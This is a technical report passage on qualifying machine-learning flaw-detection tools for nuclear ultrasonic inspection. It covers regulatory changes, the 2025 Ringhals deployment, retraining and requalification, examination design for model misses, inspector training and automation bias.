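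The ASME rules were also under revision. *NDE-related Action Items* (Orihuela and Swain, 2025) describes a plan to extend the Appendix VIII article on computer algorithms to cover the use and qualification of machine learning. A companion change would define "assisted" and "autonomous" data analysis. The distinction matters for testing because, with an autonomous system, there is no inspector's decision to grade.

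In September 2025, an NRC working group on AI asked whether the industry would prefer NRC guidance or its own approach. It warned that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete. According to the agenda in NRC (2026), the industry presented an AI qualification protocol to the NRC on 21 January 2026. NRC staff gave their perspective on machine learning the same afternoon, and an earlier talk covered human factors.

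### What retraining does to a frozen model

EPRI's field trial in early 2022 shows why a plant may want to change a model just before using it. The team first ran the model on data from the plant's previous outage, and it flagged about 5% of the data, including places where earlier repairs had left embedded indications. With the model, an analyst finished in four hours what would otherwise have taken nearly three days. But the model kept flagging a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes.

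Retraining on site cut the flagged share to 2%. With the new version, analysts took about four minutes to read each penetration, even though they recorded a reason for every flag. In a qualified inspection, however, retraining the tool would have invalidated the qualification.

The simplest alternative would have been to keep the old version and read two and a half times as much flagged data. That would have been tedious but safe, and still far quicker than reading all the data.

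The retraining removed only false flags, but a model that has learned to ignore the ordinary echo at the end of a tube might also ignore a crack there. EPRI checked the new version against benchmark data, which could reveal this problem only if the data included cracks near the ends of tubes. A requalification should therefore use the original set of flaws plus others in the places where the new version flags less.

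Running a new version of the model on stored trial data takes little time. The qualification body must do this without showing the developers the data, and must limit the number of attempts. Developers who may retrain and resubmit a model until it passes gradually fit it to the trial, even if they learn only whether it passed.

Whether inspectors need a new test after the tool is retrained depends on how its flags have changed. Someone who passed with the old version may have learned that it flags almost everything at the ends of tubes, so a place it leaves unflagged there is probably sound. Relying on that becomes unsafe after the retraining. According to Hjern, Sweden's process allows an applicant to use the technical justification to support a change to an existing qualification. For a machine-learning update, that document could reasonably cover what inspectors have to relearn.

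### Ringhals, 2025

The first qualified use was at Ringhals in Sweden, on 3 June 2025 according to ASNT's industry news page *Cybernet Systems Wins 2025 CTMA Technology Competition*. The Finnish company Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system, Wesdyne did the inspection, and SQC issued the qualification. According to EPRI Journal, no earlier application of AI in a nuclear plant had required a regulator's approval.

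Vattenfall wanted to shorten outages by reducing the hours analysts spent reading data. Leif Esp of EPRI called Vattenfall's decision to start with screening "kind of an aggressive first step". Earlier American field trials had kept the model apart from the formal inspection.

Ringhals had no suitable specimens of its own, so EPRI shipped it the mock-ups used in the United States, which are metal sections with known flaws. SQC accepted the mock-ups after reviewing their technical details. The Swedish process then required the method to pass separate open and blind qualifications, which ENIQ suggests merging.

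In the blind stage, the model had to identify every known flaw in the test samples before any analyst could look at the data, and it did. The examiners then received the areas it had flagged. Unlike the candidates in EPRI's 2022 proposal, they could also see the rest of the data. Esp reported that everyone who took the test passed.

That result is encouraging for the method, but it shows little about how much the model helped. EPRI Journal gives neither the number of examiners nor a pass rate for people who took the same test without the model. Everyone might have passed because the model or the examiners were excellent, or because the test was easy. In a better comparison, half the candidates would read the first set with the model and half without it, then the two groups would swap for a second set.

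Access to the full dataset made the test more like ordinary inspection, because examiners could look at the area around a flag before deciding what it was. But the model had flagged every flaw, so reading the unflagged data carefully could not add detections and might lead to false calls. The test therefore could not show whether an examiner had read those data carefully or ignored them.

The analysts double-checked all the data in the first outage and came to trust the model within days. The double-checking was a sensible safeguard, but its value as a measure of the model's reliability depended on how many cracks the reactor head contained. If there were three, a model that misses one crack in ten would still have flagged all of them 73% of the time. If there were none, the analysts learned that the model missed nothing they could see, but not whether it would flag a crack.

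The blind test had more flaws to find and known answers, so it was the better basis for trusting the model, but it gave no such basis for trusting the analysts to notice if the model failed. By the second outage, the analysts no longer routinely reread everything, and neither the examination nor their experience in service had shown how many unflagged cracks they would catch.

### The missing test of model misses

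The gap is easiest to see by setting out what a candidate can meet in the data:

| What the data contain | The model flags it | The model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | Both tests grade the candidate's decision | Neither test lets a candidate meet this case |
| Sound material | Both tests can reveal a false call | Only the Ringhals candidates could read it |

In the formula introduced earlier, P = *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)·*u*, *f* is the probability that the inspector reports a flagged crack, and *u* is the probability that the inspector finds an unflagged one. If the examination continues only when the model has flagged every flaw, *a* equals 1 throughout the candidate's part, so the second term is zero and the examination measures only *f*.

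This design is defensible for strict screening. The inspector never opens the unflagged data in service, so *u* is zero whatever the inspector's skill. Testing *u* would waste money that the qualification body could better use to test the model on more flaws. EPRI wrote its proposal specifically for strict screening.

The design does not suit a procedure that expects the inspector to read everything, or one that counts access to the full dataset as a safeguard. Both rely on the inspector to catch flaws the model misses, and the examination does not test that ability. It may even encourage candidates to ignore unflagged areas, which the job requires them to check, because anyone who knows the published rule can be certain that those areas contain none of the flaws they must find.

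When the model is good, the inspector's ability to catch its misses has a small effect. If *a* is 0.98, raising *u* from 0 to 0.9 leads to 18 more detections per thousand cracks. If the true value of *a* is 0.90, the same change leads to 90 more. A perfect score on a small set of flaws cannot rule out the lower value, as the calculation for 20 flaws showed. The inspector's reading of unflagged data is most valuable when the qualification result overstates the model's performance, so it should not depend on that result.

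### How many missed flaws an examination would need

The earlier rule applies here too. Finding 29 flaws out of 29 shows a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence, but all 29 must be flaws that the model has missed.

Waiting for the model to make those misses on its own is impractical. If it misses 2% of flaws, a test would need about 1,450 flaws on average to produce 29 misses (29 divided by 0.02). EPRI Journal cites an estimate of 90 minutes to review all the data from one penetration. With one flaw per penetration, a candidate would need 2,175 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Obtaining the specimens would be just as impractical. *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) notes that suitable nuclear test blocks cost more than those in other industries and that their scarcity constrained earlier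 studies.

The examiners therefore have to seed the examination with flaws that they know will carry no flag. The easiest way is to take flaws that the model has found and hide their flags. If the examiners choose these flaws at random, however, most will be easy to find. In the earlier example of hard and easy cracks, an inspector who found 90% of all cracks found only 67.5% of those the model missed. With randomly hidden flags, that inspector would score close to 90%, which would overstate how well they catch real misses.

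Cracks that the model only just flagged would be a better choice. Raising the threshold slightly for the examination would remove the flags from these cracks first, and they are probably more like the cracks that the model would miss in a plant. Real misses from the model's development would be better still, if the developers have kept enough of them. ENIQ's trial would also supply some, because a model can pass it despite missing flaws below the detection target. These flaws are likely to be difficult for inspectors too, so examiners should not apply the grading standard for larger flaws.

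Simulated flaws could increase the supply of test flaws. Meyer and Holmes describe "virtual flaws", which researchers create by digitally altering the recorded response of a physical flaw. The two main standards for measuring POD neither cover nor endorse their use, and an examiner would have to show that they look real. EPRI also used this kind of technology to train its model. If the examination used the same method, the model might detect the simulated flaws too easily, and the few it missed could be artefacts of the simulation that would never occur in steel.

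Even with plenty of seeded flaws, requiring an individual inspector to find 29 out of 29 is harsh. An inspector who finds 95% of the model's misses would pass only 23% of the time. Allowing one miss requires 46 flaws for the same assurance, and that inspector would still fail about two times in three. The standard could reasonably be lower, since the inspector is a second check on these flaws. Finding at least 15 of 20 would show with 95% confidence that the inspector catches more than half. An inspector with a true rate of 90% would almost always pass, while one with a rate of 67.5% would pass about one time in three.

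The harder problem is that candidates read the data differently when the model misses many of the flaws in an examination. If 20 of 60 flaws have no flag, candidates will soon notice that the tool is unreliable and search the remaining data more carefully than they would in a plant. The test would then measure what they can find when suspicious, which is worth knowing but probably better than their normal performance. If the examiners keep the misses down to a realistic 2%, they again need 1,450 flaws.

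One solution is to use two tests. In the first, each candidate reads a set of data with no flags, chosen to contain flaws that are difficult for the model to detect. This tests whether the candidate has the skill to find them, without deceiving anyone. In the second, the candidate works with the model on a long, mostly sound set in which one or two flaws have no flag. Each result is weak evidence about the individual candidate, but the qualification body can combine the results of all candidates. Thirty candidates who each encounter one unflagged flaw would provide 30 results, with unflagged flaws occurring at close to a realistic rate, provided that the flaws vary and earlier candidates do not tell later ones about them.

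## What an inspector must understand about the model

Inspectors are more likely to catch a model's mistakes if they know where it tends to make them, but organisations disagree about how much inspectors need to learn. ENIQ sees no change for inspectors because, to them, a qualified model is one more piece of versioned software. EPRI wrote in 2022 that people need no specific training or knowledge to run its models. Kinsey argued in July 2026 that users need new abilities: to question a model's output, understand its limits and how it fails, recognise doubtful results, and know when to override it.

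EPRI and Kinsey are partly describing different tasks. Hardly anyone would need a course to run EPRI's tool. The user copies the ultrasonic file to a box that acts like an external drive, and the results open in a web browser, probably in less than a minute. But EPRI leaves it to a qualified inspector to decide whether a flag marks real damage. An ultrasonics certificate covers part of that decision, because the holder has shown that they can tell a crack from a weld bead, but it doesn't cover whether the model was suited to the data. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, a study for the NRC, point out that a model returns a result for any input. The output for a file from the wrong probe can look as tidy as the output for a file from the right one.

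ENIQ's view has the same problem. Conventional automated analysis applies written rules that an inspector can look up. ENIQ itself accepts that a model's learned criteria are more obscure, and that a model may miss an indication that a human inspector would consider relevant. If the software can fail in this new way, inspectors need to learn about it.

Kinsey's list is a better starting point, but it names abilities without specifying the knowledge they require. Kinsey concedes that "AI literacy", a term that European law also uses, is harder to define and test than a skill such as reading a radiograph. A practical way to define it is to list the errors an inspector could make with a model and identify the knowledge that would prevent each one. That knowledge does not include programming or the mathematics of neural networks.

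### What the training data covered

The first error is to treat unflagged metal as sound when the model was trained on very few examples of the kind of flaw that might be there.

Sun and colleagues trained a small model on ultrasonic images of one stainless-steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 30% of the plate's thickness in depth. Each image was a cross-section, so a single flaw appeared in many neighbouring images. On a second plate with similar cuts, the model flagged 83% of the flawed images. On a section of pipe with three fatigue cracks, which lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, it flagged 31%. A score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a flaw was missed, because one flagged image may be enough to lead the inspector to it.

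A score of zero does mean a missed flaw. In 2025, Elen and colleagues reported testing a model trained on the same plate on images of the same pipe section. It classified all 480 images as sound, although 128 showed one of the three cracks. Its accuracy was still 73% because the other 352 images were sound.

More training data doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues roughly doubled the training set by adding images from the second plate, the model recognised 95% of the flawed images from the pipe section, but it also flagged half of the sound ones, up from 8%. The new saw cuts were much like the old ones, so the extra images added little variety. An inspector should therefore ask what a model's training scans contained, as well as how many there were.

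An inspector should know which flaw types, sizes and positions were in the training data, and which materials and weld designs. The inspector should also know which flaws were real and which were simulated, since EPRI's first model for reactor heads had only simulated examples of flaws running around the tube. An inspector who reviews all the inspection data can then look harder at the cases the training data covers least. In strict screening, the inspector sees only what the model flags and can't do this, so the knowledge matters most to the person who writes the limits of the procedure.

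These laboratory models were trained on one or two specimens at a time, which let the researchers isolate causes. A commercial model with broader training should perform better. The results are therefore a good guide to the kinds of errors that can occur, but not to their frequency.

### Unfamiliar equipment, geometry and settings

The model may also flag nothing because it can't read the data, for example when a technician has fitted a spare probe of another type or an analyst has exported the file with different settings.

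The table shows what happened to the laboratory models when Sun and colleagues changed one or more conditions. A shear-wave probe vibrates the metal at right angles to the direction the sound travels, and a longitudinal-wave probe vibrates it along that direction.

| Training data | Test data | Flawed images flagged | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, shear waves, 45° | Similar plate, same probe | 83% | 5% |
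| Same | Similar plate, without the usual gain adjustment | 28% | 0% |
| Same | Similar plate, images not cropped | 0% | 0% |
| Same | Same plate, longitudinal waves | 35% | 0% |
| Same | Same plate, 60° beam | 0% | 0% |
| Same | Weld between dissimilar metals | 7% | 2% |
| Plate, shear waves, 60° | Same plate, 45° beam | 99% | 84% |
| Plate, shear waves, 70° | Same plate, 45° beam | 80% | 4% |

The gain and cropping results are perhaps the most worrying for daily work. Gain is the amplification of the signal, and cropping removes the parts of the image that hold surface noise and repeated reflections. An inspector adjusts to such changes without much thought, but the model went from finding most of the flawed images to finding few or none. On another specimen, leaving out the gain adjustment slightly improved detection, so the effect is hard to predict. The researchers also could not explain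 why the 70° model succeeded on 45° data. Since nobody can tell by intuition which changes are harmless, the inspector should use only the equipment and settings that the procedure allows.

The tests compared beam angles at least 10° apart, so they don't show whether a worn probe whose angle is off by 3°, like the one in the earlier weld example, would affect a model's output. A qualification trial could easily include such a probe.

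Inspectors need to recognise two warning signs. The first is a rise in false calls, which ENIQ expects on unfamiliar data and which occurred with the 60° model. The second is an absence of false calls, which accompanied several of the worst failures in the table. An inspector who has learned to watch only for too many flags would mistake this for a good result.

An inspector should stop when the model produces too few flags. In EPRI's field trial, most flags came from the weld interface or from mechanical marks, which are normal features of the component. If a model that usually flags these features flags almost nothing on several tubes in a row, the inspector should check the probe, the settings and the file before signing the report.

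### The threshold and the version

A flag means only that an echo's score exceeded the threshold. An inspector who doesn't know this may treat an unflagged echo as cleared, even though its score may have been just below the threshold.

The inspector also needs to know that detections and false calls usually rise together. Elen and colleagues compared two models trained on the same plate and tested on the same pipe. One missed eight flawed images and made no false calls among 327 sound ones. The other missed only one flawed image but flagged 183 of the sound ones. These were two different models, but a user setting the threshold on a single model faces the same trade-off. Someone facing a long list of harmless flags late in an outage may want to raise the threshold. If the software allows it, that one change can weaken a qualified inspection, and the remaining flags will not show that it has.

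A new version of the model can also change the balance between missed flaws and false calls. The April 2025 version of the commercial tool the researchers tested missed three flaws, while the June version found them all but made more false calls. *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* (Elen, 2025) describes the same pattern in versions received in April and July. The developer may have retrained the model, lowered the threshold or done both, and an inspector can't tell which from the tool's flags.

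Inspectors should check the model's version number against the procedure before opening the first file, as they check the beam angle before a scan. When the version changes, they need a short account of what the model now flags more or less often, and whether anyone has tested the places it no longer flags.

A model that makes fewer false calls may also miss more flaws. Sun and colleagues had a model that flagged almost every image of one plate, sound or flawed. After they retrained it on more varied flaws, it flagged only 22% of the sound images, but it also recognised only 46% of the images of one saw cut, down from 100%. The retraining was well worth it, because the old model flagged nearly everything and was therefore useless. Even so, an inspector who noticed only the drop in flags would not have known that the model now missed more than half the images of that cut.

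### Duplicate flags

A model may place several flags on a single crack. In an example from Elen and colleagues, the output file listed six indications for a specimen with a fatigue crack and a machined notch. One correctly marked the crack and another marked the notch. Three more marked other parts of the same crack, and the last had a size of zero in every direction.

The duplicates occur because one crack can return several echoes, such as one from its base and another from its tip. When sound strikes the crack, some of it also changes to another type of wave, which arrives at a different time and appears as a separate echo. The model flags these echoes because they look like flaws, and it doesn't always group them as one crack.

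An inspector who doesn't know that one crack can produce several flags could report four cracks where there is one. A more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a second crack close to the first, which an inspector might do after learning that extra flags are usually duplicates. A "duplicate" can also be the most useful flag, because the inspector may need the tip echo to measure the crack's height. Inspectors should group flags by working out the path of the sound, not just by how close the flags are on the screen.

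Very small flags need the same care. The researchers rejected indications with no size but kept those of up to 2 mm, because a few of them appeared to come from a flaw.

### Accuracy, precision and rare flaws

Suppliers and researchers report a model's performance as several percentages, and an inspector who confuses them may trust the wrong tool. Accuracy is the share of all the model's decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of the model's flags that mark real flaws. The detection rate is the share of real flaws that the model flags.

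These measures differed widely in the commercial tool's April results. The tool missed three flaws at a detection rate of 92.5%, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision was 44%, which implies about 47 false calls, since 37/(37 + 47) = 0.44. Elen and colleagues give its accuracy as 42%, well below the 73% of the laboratory model that found no cracks.

The two accuracy figures measure different things. The laboratory model had to classify each image as flawed or sound, so its accuracy includes the sound images it classified correctly. The commercial tool marks places in a scan, so there is no fixed number of sound places to count. Its accuracy is the number of correct flags divided by the total of correct flags, false calls and misses, which is 37/(37 + 47 + 3), or about 42%. Precision also depends on the counting rules. The researchers counted only one flag per flaw, and precision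 would have been lower if they had treated duplicate flags as false calls.

An inspector cannot tell from these figures what share of flags will be real in a plant, because a plant contains far fewer flaws than a set of mock-ups. Suppose a component has 10,000 regions, of which 5 are flawed, and the model flags 200. Even if it flags all 5 flaws, only 5 of its 200 flags, or 2.5%, are real. If it misses one, only 2% are real.

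In the best case, the model correctly classifies all 5 flawed regions and 9,800 of the sound ones, so its accuracy is 98.05%. A program that never flagged anything would correctly classify all 9,995 sound regions and have a higher accuracy, 99.95%, despite missing every flaw. An inspector who understands this will not judge a model by a brochure that quotes only its accuracy.

Inspectors also need to know that long runs of harmless flags are normal. If the 200 flags in the example come in random order, an inspector will dismiss about 33 harmless ones on average before reaching the first real flaw. An inspector who doesn't expect this may start reporting ordinary weld echoes as cracks, or may conclude that the tool is broken and stop looking properly.

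Even the term "false" needs explaining. EPRI applied it only to the roughly 13% of field-trial flags that came from unexplained noise. It considered flags on the weld interface justified because an inspector has to look at those echoes to dismiss them. That is a fair way to judge the software, but an inspector who hears "13% false" could easily assume the other 87% are flaws.

### Confidence scores

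Some tools display a score beside each flag, often as a percentage. A score of 90% means a nine-in-ten chance of a crack only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes, and if flaws are as common in the plant as in the data they used for the check.

The second condition almost never holds. More than half the images from the plate on which Sun and colleagues trained their first model were flawed (406 of 694). Suppose a developer checks a model on data that are half flawed and finds that nine out of ten images scoring 90% contain a flaw, which is nine flawed images for every sound one. In the plant with 5 flawed regions in 10,000, sound regions are 1,999 times as common as flawed ones. A region that scores 90% there is therefore about 222 times as likely to be sound as flawed (1,999 divided by 9), and the chance of a flaw is less than half a per cent. This assumes that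 flawed and sound regions look the same in the plant as in the developer's data. If they don't, the score is even less informative.

A model also gives a confidence percentage when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 student and qualified radiographers viewed X-rays of arms and hands, along with a model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The researchers deliberately used a model that had done well on its laboratory test set but was right in only 12 of 21 hospital examinations. The model's feedback generally improved the radiographers' accuracy, but not when the model was wrong.

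Even the direction of the scale can vary. The factory software in the next experiment scored items from 0 ("most certainly defective") to 100 ("most certainly faultless"), and any score below 90 was suspect. An inspector used to a tool on which high scores mean danger could take a score of 85 as a strong sign of a defect, when it is only slightly below the threshold for suspicion.

An inspector can reasonably use scores to decide which flags to examine first, but should examine low-scoring flags as carefully as high-scoring ones, because a flag that barely passed the threshold may mark a tight crack with a weak echo.

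### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's output, or that look most abnormal. It is supposed to let the user compare the model's reasoning with their own. If the colour lies on a scratch rather than the weld, the user has grounds to reject the flag.

The best industrial evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw the model's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The workers with heat maps found 93% of the defects, against 82% for the others. They also overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, against 86.4% for the others, and took no longer over each board.

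The same researchers then gave 113 radiologists 50 chest X-rays, with less encouraging results. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to healthy and diseased cases, rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with heat maps. But radiologists with heat maps found the same share of lesions as those without, and they overruled fewer of the model's wrong predictions (50.8%, against 57.7%).

The difference between the tasks may explain this. A worker whom a heat map directs to an empty space on a circuit board can see that a component is missing. A faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it, and the heat map can then make a wrong prediction seem more plausible. Telling a crack from a weld bead in an ultrasonic image is closer to the radiologists' task. The factory result is therefore good evidence for using heat maps on visible defects, but weak evidence for using them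 in weld inspection.

A wider review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), found similar results across 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Clinicians often liked heat maps and similar displays, but in the stronger studies these rarely improved diagnosis. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without the model, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 45 emergency physicians used heat maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

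Explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases, did better in the review. In a study of 16 readers, these explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The largest study in their favour had 118 participants, but they were not experts, and the study measured outcomes such as understanding and trust. The evidence is promising but thin, and none of it comes from weld inspection. Still, an inspection company could try the idea cheaply by giving inspectors a small library of confirmed cracks and harmless echoes that the model gave similar scores.

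Inspectors who have heat maps need to know that the maps show where the model responded, not whether an echo comes from a crack. Colour in the wrong place is a good reason to doubt a flag, but colour in the right place doesn't confirm a crack. A precise box around the indication, which EPRI was developing for welds between dissimilar metals, may offer much of the practical benefit without suggesting that the software has explained its reasoning. A better display would not settle the broader question of how inspectors respond to wrong advice.

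### What Levels 1, 2 and 3 each need

Certification already divides inspection work by responsibility, and knowledge of the model can follow the same lines.

| Level | What the holder should know about the model | What the holder should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approved probe, angle, gain, export settings and software version | Notice a mismatch or an unusual number of flags, then stop and report it |
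| 2 | Weak points in the training data, the threshold, duplicates, base rates, and the limits of scores and heat maps | Judge each flag, and refuse to rely on the model when the data fall outside its scope |
| 3 | How the developers labelled the data, kept test specimens separate and chose their performance measures | Set the limits of use, assess an update and decide what inspectors must relearn |

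Level 1 inspectors don't interpret the data, but they often set up the equipment, and the tests with other probes and gain settings show how a small change in setup could ruin the analysis. They need to know only a few facts about the model, and those facts belong in the written instruction they already follow.

The Level 3 holder must know enough to question the supplier. Sun and colleagues recommend testing a model on specimens not used in its training, because it can otherwise learn to recognise the specimen instead of the flaw. They also found that wrong labels could reduce accuracy by 20% or more. A Level 3 holder who accepts "95% accurate on test data" without asking about the test specimens and the labels could approve a model that has never been tested on a weld outside its training data.

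Radiologists have gone further in writing down such requirements. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline et al., 2025) sets out a syllabus on behalf of four American professional societies, with separate requirements for people who use a model, people who buy it, physicians who help to develop it, and developers. Users should know the purpose for which the regulator cleared the tool, how its training data can limit it, and how a new scanner or a different group of patients may impair its performance. They should also know the difference between a model designed to be explainable and a heat map added afterwards.

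A Level 2 inspector closely matches the user role in the syllabus. A Level 3 holder combines much of the buyer's role, which includes checking the tool's performance and monitoring it after purchase, with the role of the physician who advises on labels and test measures. The syllabus has no separate role for the person who collects the data, so inspection schemes would have to write the Level 1 part themselves. They could also adopt a proposal from Kitamura and colleagues, missing from Kinsey's list, that every user have a named contact to alert if the model's performance suddenly worsens. Without one, an inspector who notices something odd may work around it.

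The syllabus lists competences but not how to teach them, and radiology has no settled way to teach or test them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes broad agreement on the core topics but little consensus among training programmes. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* (2026) notes that objective assessments of competence are uncommon.

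Inspection schemes should test whether inspectors understand the tool through practical tasks, rather than have them sign a form to confirm that they do. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's explanations. The tasks need not take long. An examiner could give a Level 2 candidate an output file with six flags and ask how many flaws it shows. The next file could come from the wrong probe and carry no flags, and the candidate would pass by refusing to sign it.

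## How inspectors respond to right and wrong advice

An inspector who knows that a model can be wrong may still follow its wrong advice. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes flight-simulator research on pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert. When they got such an alert in the simulator, they followed it. Those pilots would have passed a written test. To learn how people really use a tool, researchers have to plant errors in its advice and count how many people accept them, as well as how often people reject correct advice.

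### Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's advice, or its silence, without sufficient checking. It produces errors of omission, such as missing a crack because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, such as reporting a harmless echo because the tool flagged it, despite contrary data. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) cites a flight-simulation experiment in which people with an automated aid had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 97% for people without one. Of those with the aid, 65% followed a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

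Relying on a good tool is usually sensible, which makes the habit hard to break. In the earlier example, a component has 10,000 regions, 5 of them flawed, and the model flags 98% of flaws, so on average it leaves one flaw unflagged in every ten such inspections. An inspector who reads all the unflagged data would typically do so for years before there was a missed flaw to find. Stein calls what tends to follow "learned carelessness", and warns that a tool that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The analysts at Ringhals had stopped routinely rereading everything by their second outage.

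Rarity also affects people who are still trying hard. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, as saying that misses rise as a disease becomes rarer among the images. Airport screeners have the same problem, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes to a shift in how readily they report a threat. In the example, one region in 2,000 is flawed, but the rate is only about one in 98,000 among the 9,800 regions the model leaves unflagged. An inspector checking those regions for flaws the model missed is looking for something nearly 50 times rarer than before.

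Disuse means rejecting or ignoring a tool's advice when it is right, and false alarms are a common cause. Huegli (2021), who studied airport security screeners working with automatic explosives detection, describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones. The full study, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger's *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), concludes that operators need clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half the alarms are right. A flaw-detection model in a plant will almost always produce more false alarms than correct ones, as did the commercial tool that Elen and colleagues tested, even on mock-ups full of flaws. A procedure should therefore tell inspectors what they must check before dismissing an alarm.

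Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust. Bertović cites military experiments in which 67% to 84% of participants underused a target-detection aid, and other work in which people lost confidence after an aid failed at something easy. An inspector who sees a model miss an obvious flaw may conclude that the model is useless, even if it is good at finding flaws that are hard for the inspector to detect.

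### Bertović's experiment with a detection and sizing aid

Bertović, a psychologist, did her doctoral research at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. One of her experiments tested whether people inspecting welds in canisters for burying spent nuclear fuel would correct an aid that finds and measures flaws.

The seventy NDT trainees who took part had some experience of inspection but none of evaluating recorded data, so Bertović first trained them for half an hour in simple image software. Each trainee then received seven eddy-current images containing 36 indications of real defects, along with report sheets that listed the position and size of each indication. Bertović had prepared the sheets herself and planted seven errors in them, but the trainees believed that automated software had produced the sheets.

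The trainees had to check the sheets. For each indication, they were supposed to zoom in, measure its brightness, and determine the indication's size by outlining every connected pixel above a set value. Half the trainees read beforehand that the software was "almost always correct", and the other half that it was "not always correct". Bertović later excluded two people who had changed almost every size, leaving 68.

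| Planted error | Number planted | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Indication left off the sheet | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 |

The average trainee accepted about 3.8 of the 7 errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. Screen recordings of 44 trainees help explain why. Only 57% zoomed in on every indication, and only 39% measured every one. Those who overlooked two or three of the missing indications zoomed in much less often than those who overlooked one or none. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because trainees could not zoom in on indications they had not noticed. But trainees who accepted more of the wrong sizes and false calls also zoomed in less, even though those indications were already marked.

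The trainees also introduced errors into correct results. The sheets contained 31 entirely correct entries, but 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct size, and 15% made an error on at least one correct detection. Overall, the trainees raised the detection rate from the aid's 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. The loss in sizing accuracy is serious because the inspection's limits depend on flaw size.

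Distrust of the aid may not be why trainees changed correct sizes. Bertović suspects that many misapplied the sizing rule or typed a value into the wrong spreadsheet. If distrust had been the cause, trainees who changed more correct entries should have accepted fewer planted errors, but the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.09). More than 60% of the trainees accepted at least two planted errors and also introduced errors of their own. Advice about how much to trust the aid would have solved only half of their problem, because they also needed practice in measuring.

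The results give values for the formula introduced earlier, P = *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)·*u*. The aid listed 33 of 36 indications, so *a* is 0.917. The trainees kept 99% of the indications it listed correctly, so *f* is about 0.99. They found an average of 1.25 of the 3 it missed, so *u* is about 0.42. The formula then gives P = 0.94, the same as the measured detection rate.

It is unclear whether the aid caused the low value of *u*. No control group read the eddy-current images unaided, so nobody knows how many of the three missing indications the trainees would have found by themselves. In another of Bertović's experiments, people from a similar background read ultrasonic images without an aid and missed only about one indication in 37, but the images and the inspection method were different.

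The experiment probably understates how readily people accept errors from a good tool. About 18% of the results the trainees had to check were wrong, and every trainee encountered an error within the first two images. Users would have far less reason to suspect a model that made its first mistake after months of good results. However, experienced analysts might have caught more errors than trainees using unfamiliar software.

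### Checking a person instead of a machine

Bertović also asked whether people work less carefully when a colleague shares the job. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it would weaken any arrangement in which two people read the same data.

In the first of two experiments, 29 people, mostly trainees, evaluated 20 ultrasonic images twice. Bertović told them before one session that they were working alone, and before the other that a partner would do the same task after them. They performed equally well both times, missing about one indication and measuring five or six wrongly. This is reassuring, but doing the same task twice may have made the instruction easy to ignore.

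In the second experiment, 55 trainees, trainers and researchers checked report sheets supposedly filled in by another inspector. Some were told that this inspector had long experience. The sheets omitted three indications and contained two false calls and eight wrong sizes. Bertović had planned only four of the wrong sizes and discovered the other four afterwards, which shows that establishing the right answers is hard even for an experiment.

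Knowing about the inspector's experience made no difference. Checkers in both groups reduced the number of missed indications and false calls, but not of sizing errors. They also rated their own work above their partner's, with a median of 5 out of 7 against 4. Bertović's explanation is that the supposed expert's work was so visibly poor that the checkers made up for it. The experiment therefore does not show how carefully people check a colleague who is nearly always right, which is more common and more like working with a good model.

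Bertović cites an experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel in which people monitored an automated system less closely when they believed that a partner was monitoring it too. Telling people that they would receive feedback on their own performance reduced the effect. Stein cites evidence that teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Two inspectors who see the same stretch of data with no flags have the same reason to skip it, so a second inspector helps most if they do not see the model's output.

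### What the NRC's research found about inspectors' errors

*Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) summarises a five-year NRC programme on how ultrasonic inspectors work and why they miss flaws. The researchers reviewed incidents, analysed the work task by task and interviewed 37 examiners. They did not test machine-learning tools, but inspectors already receive advice from drawings, briefings and earlier reports, and the incidents show what happens when that advice is wrong.

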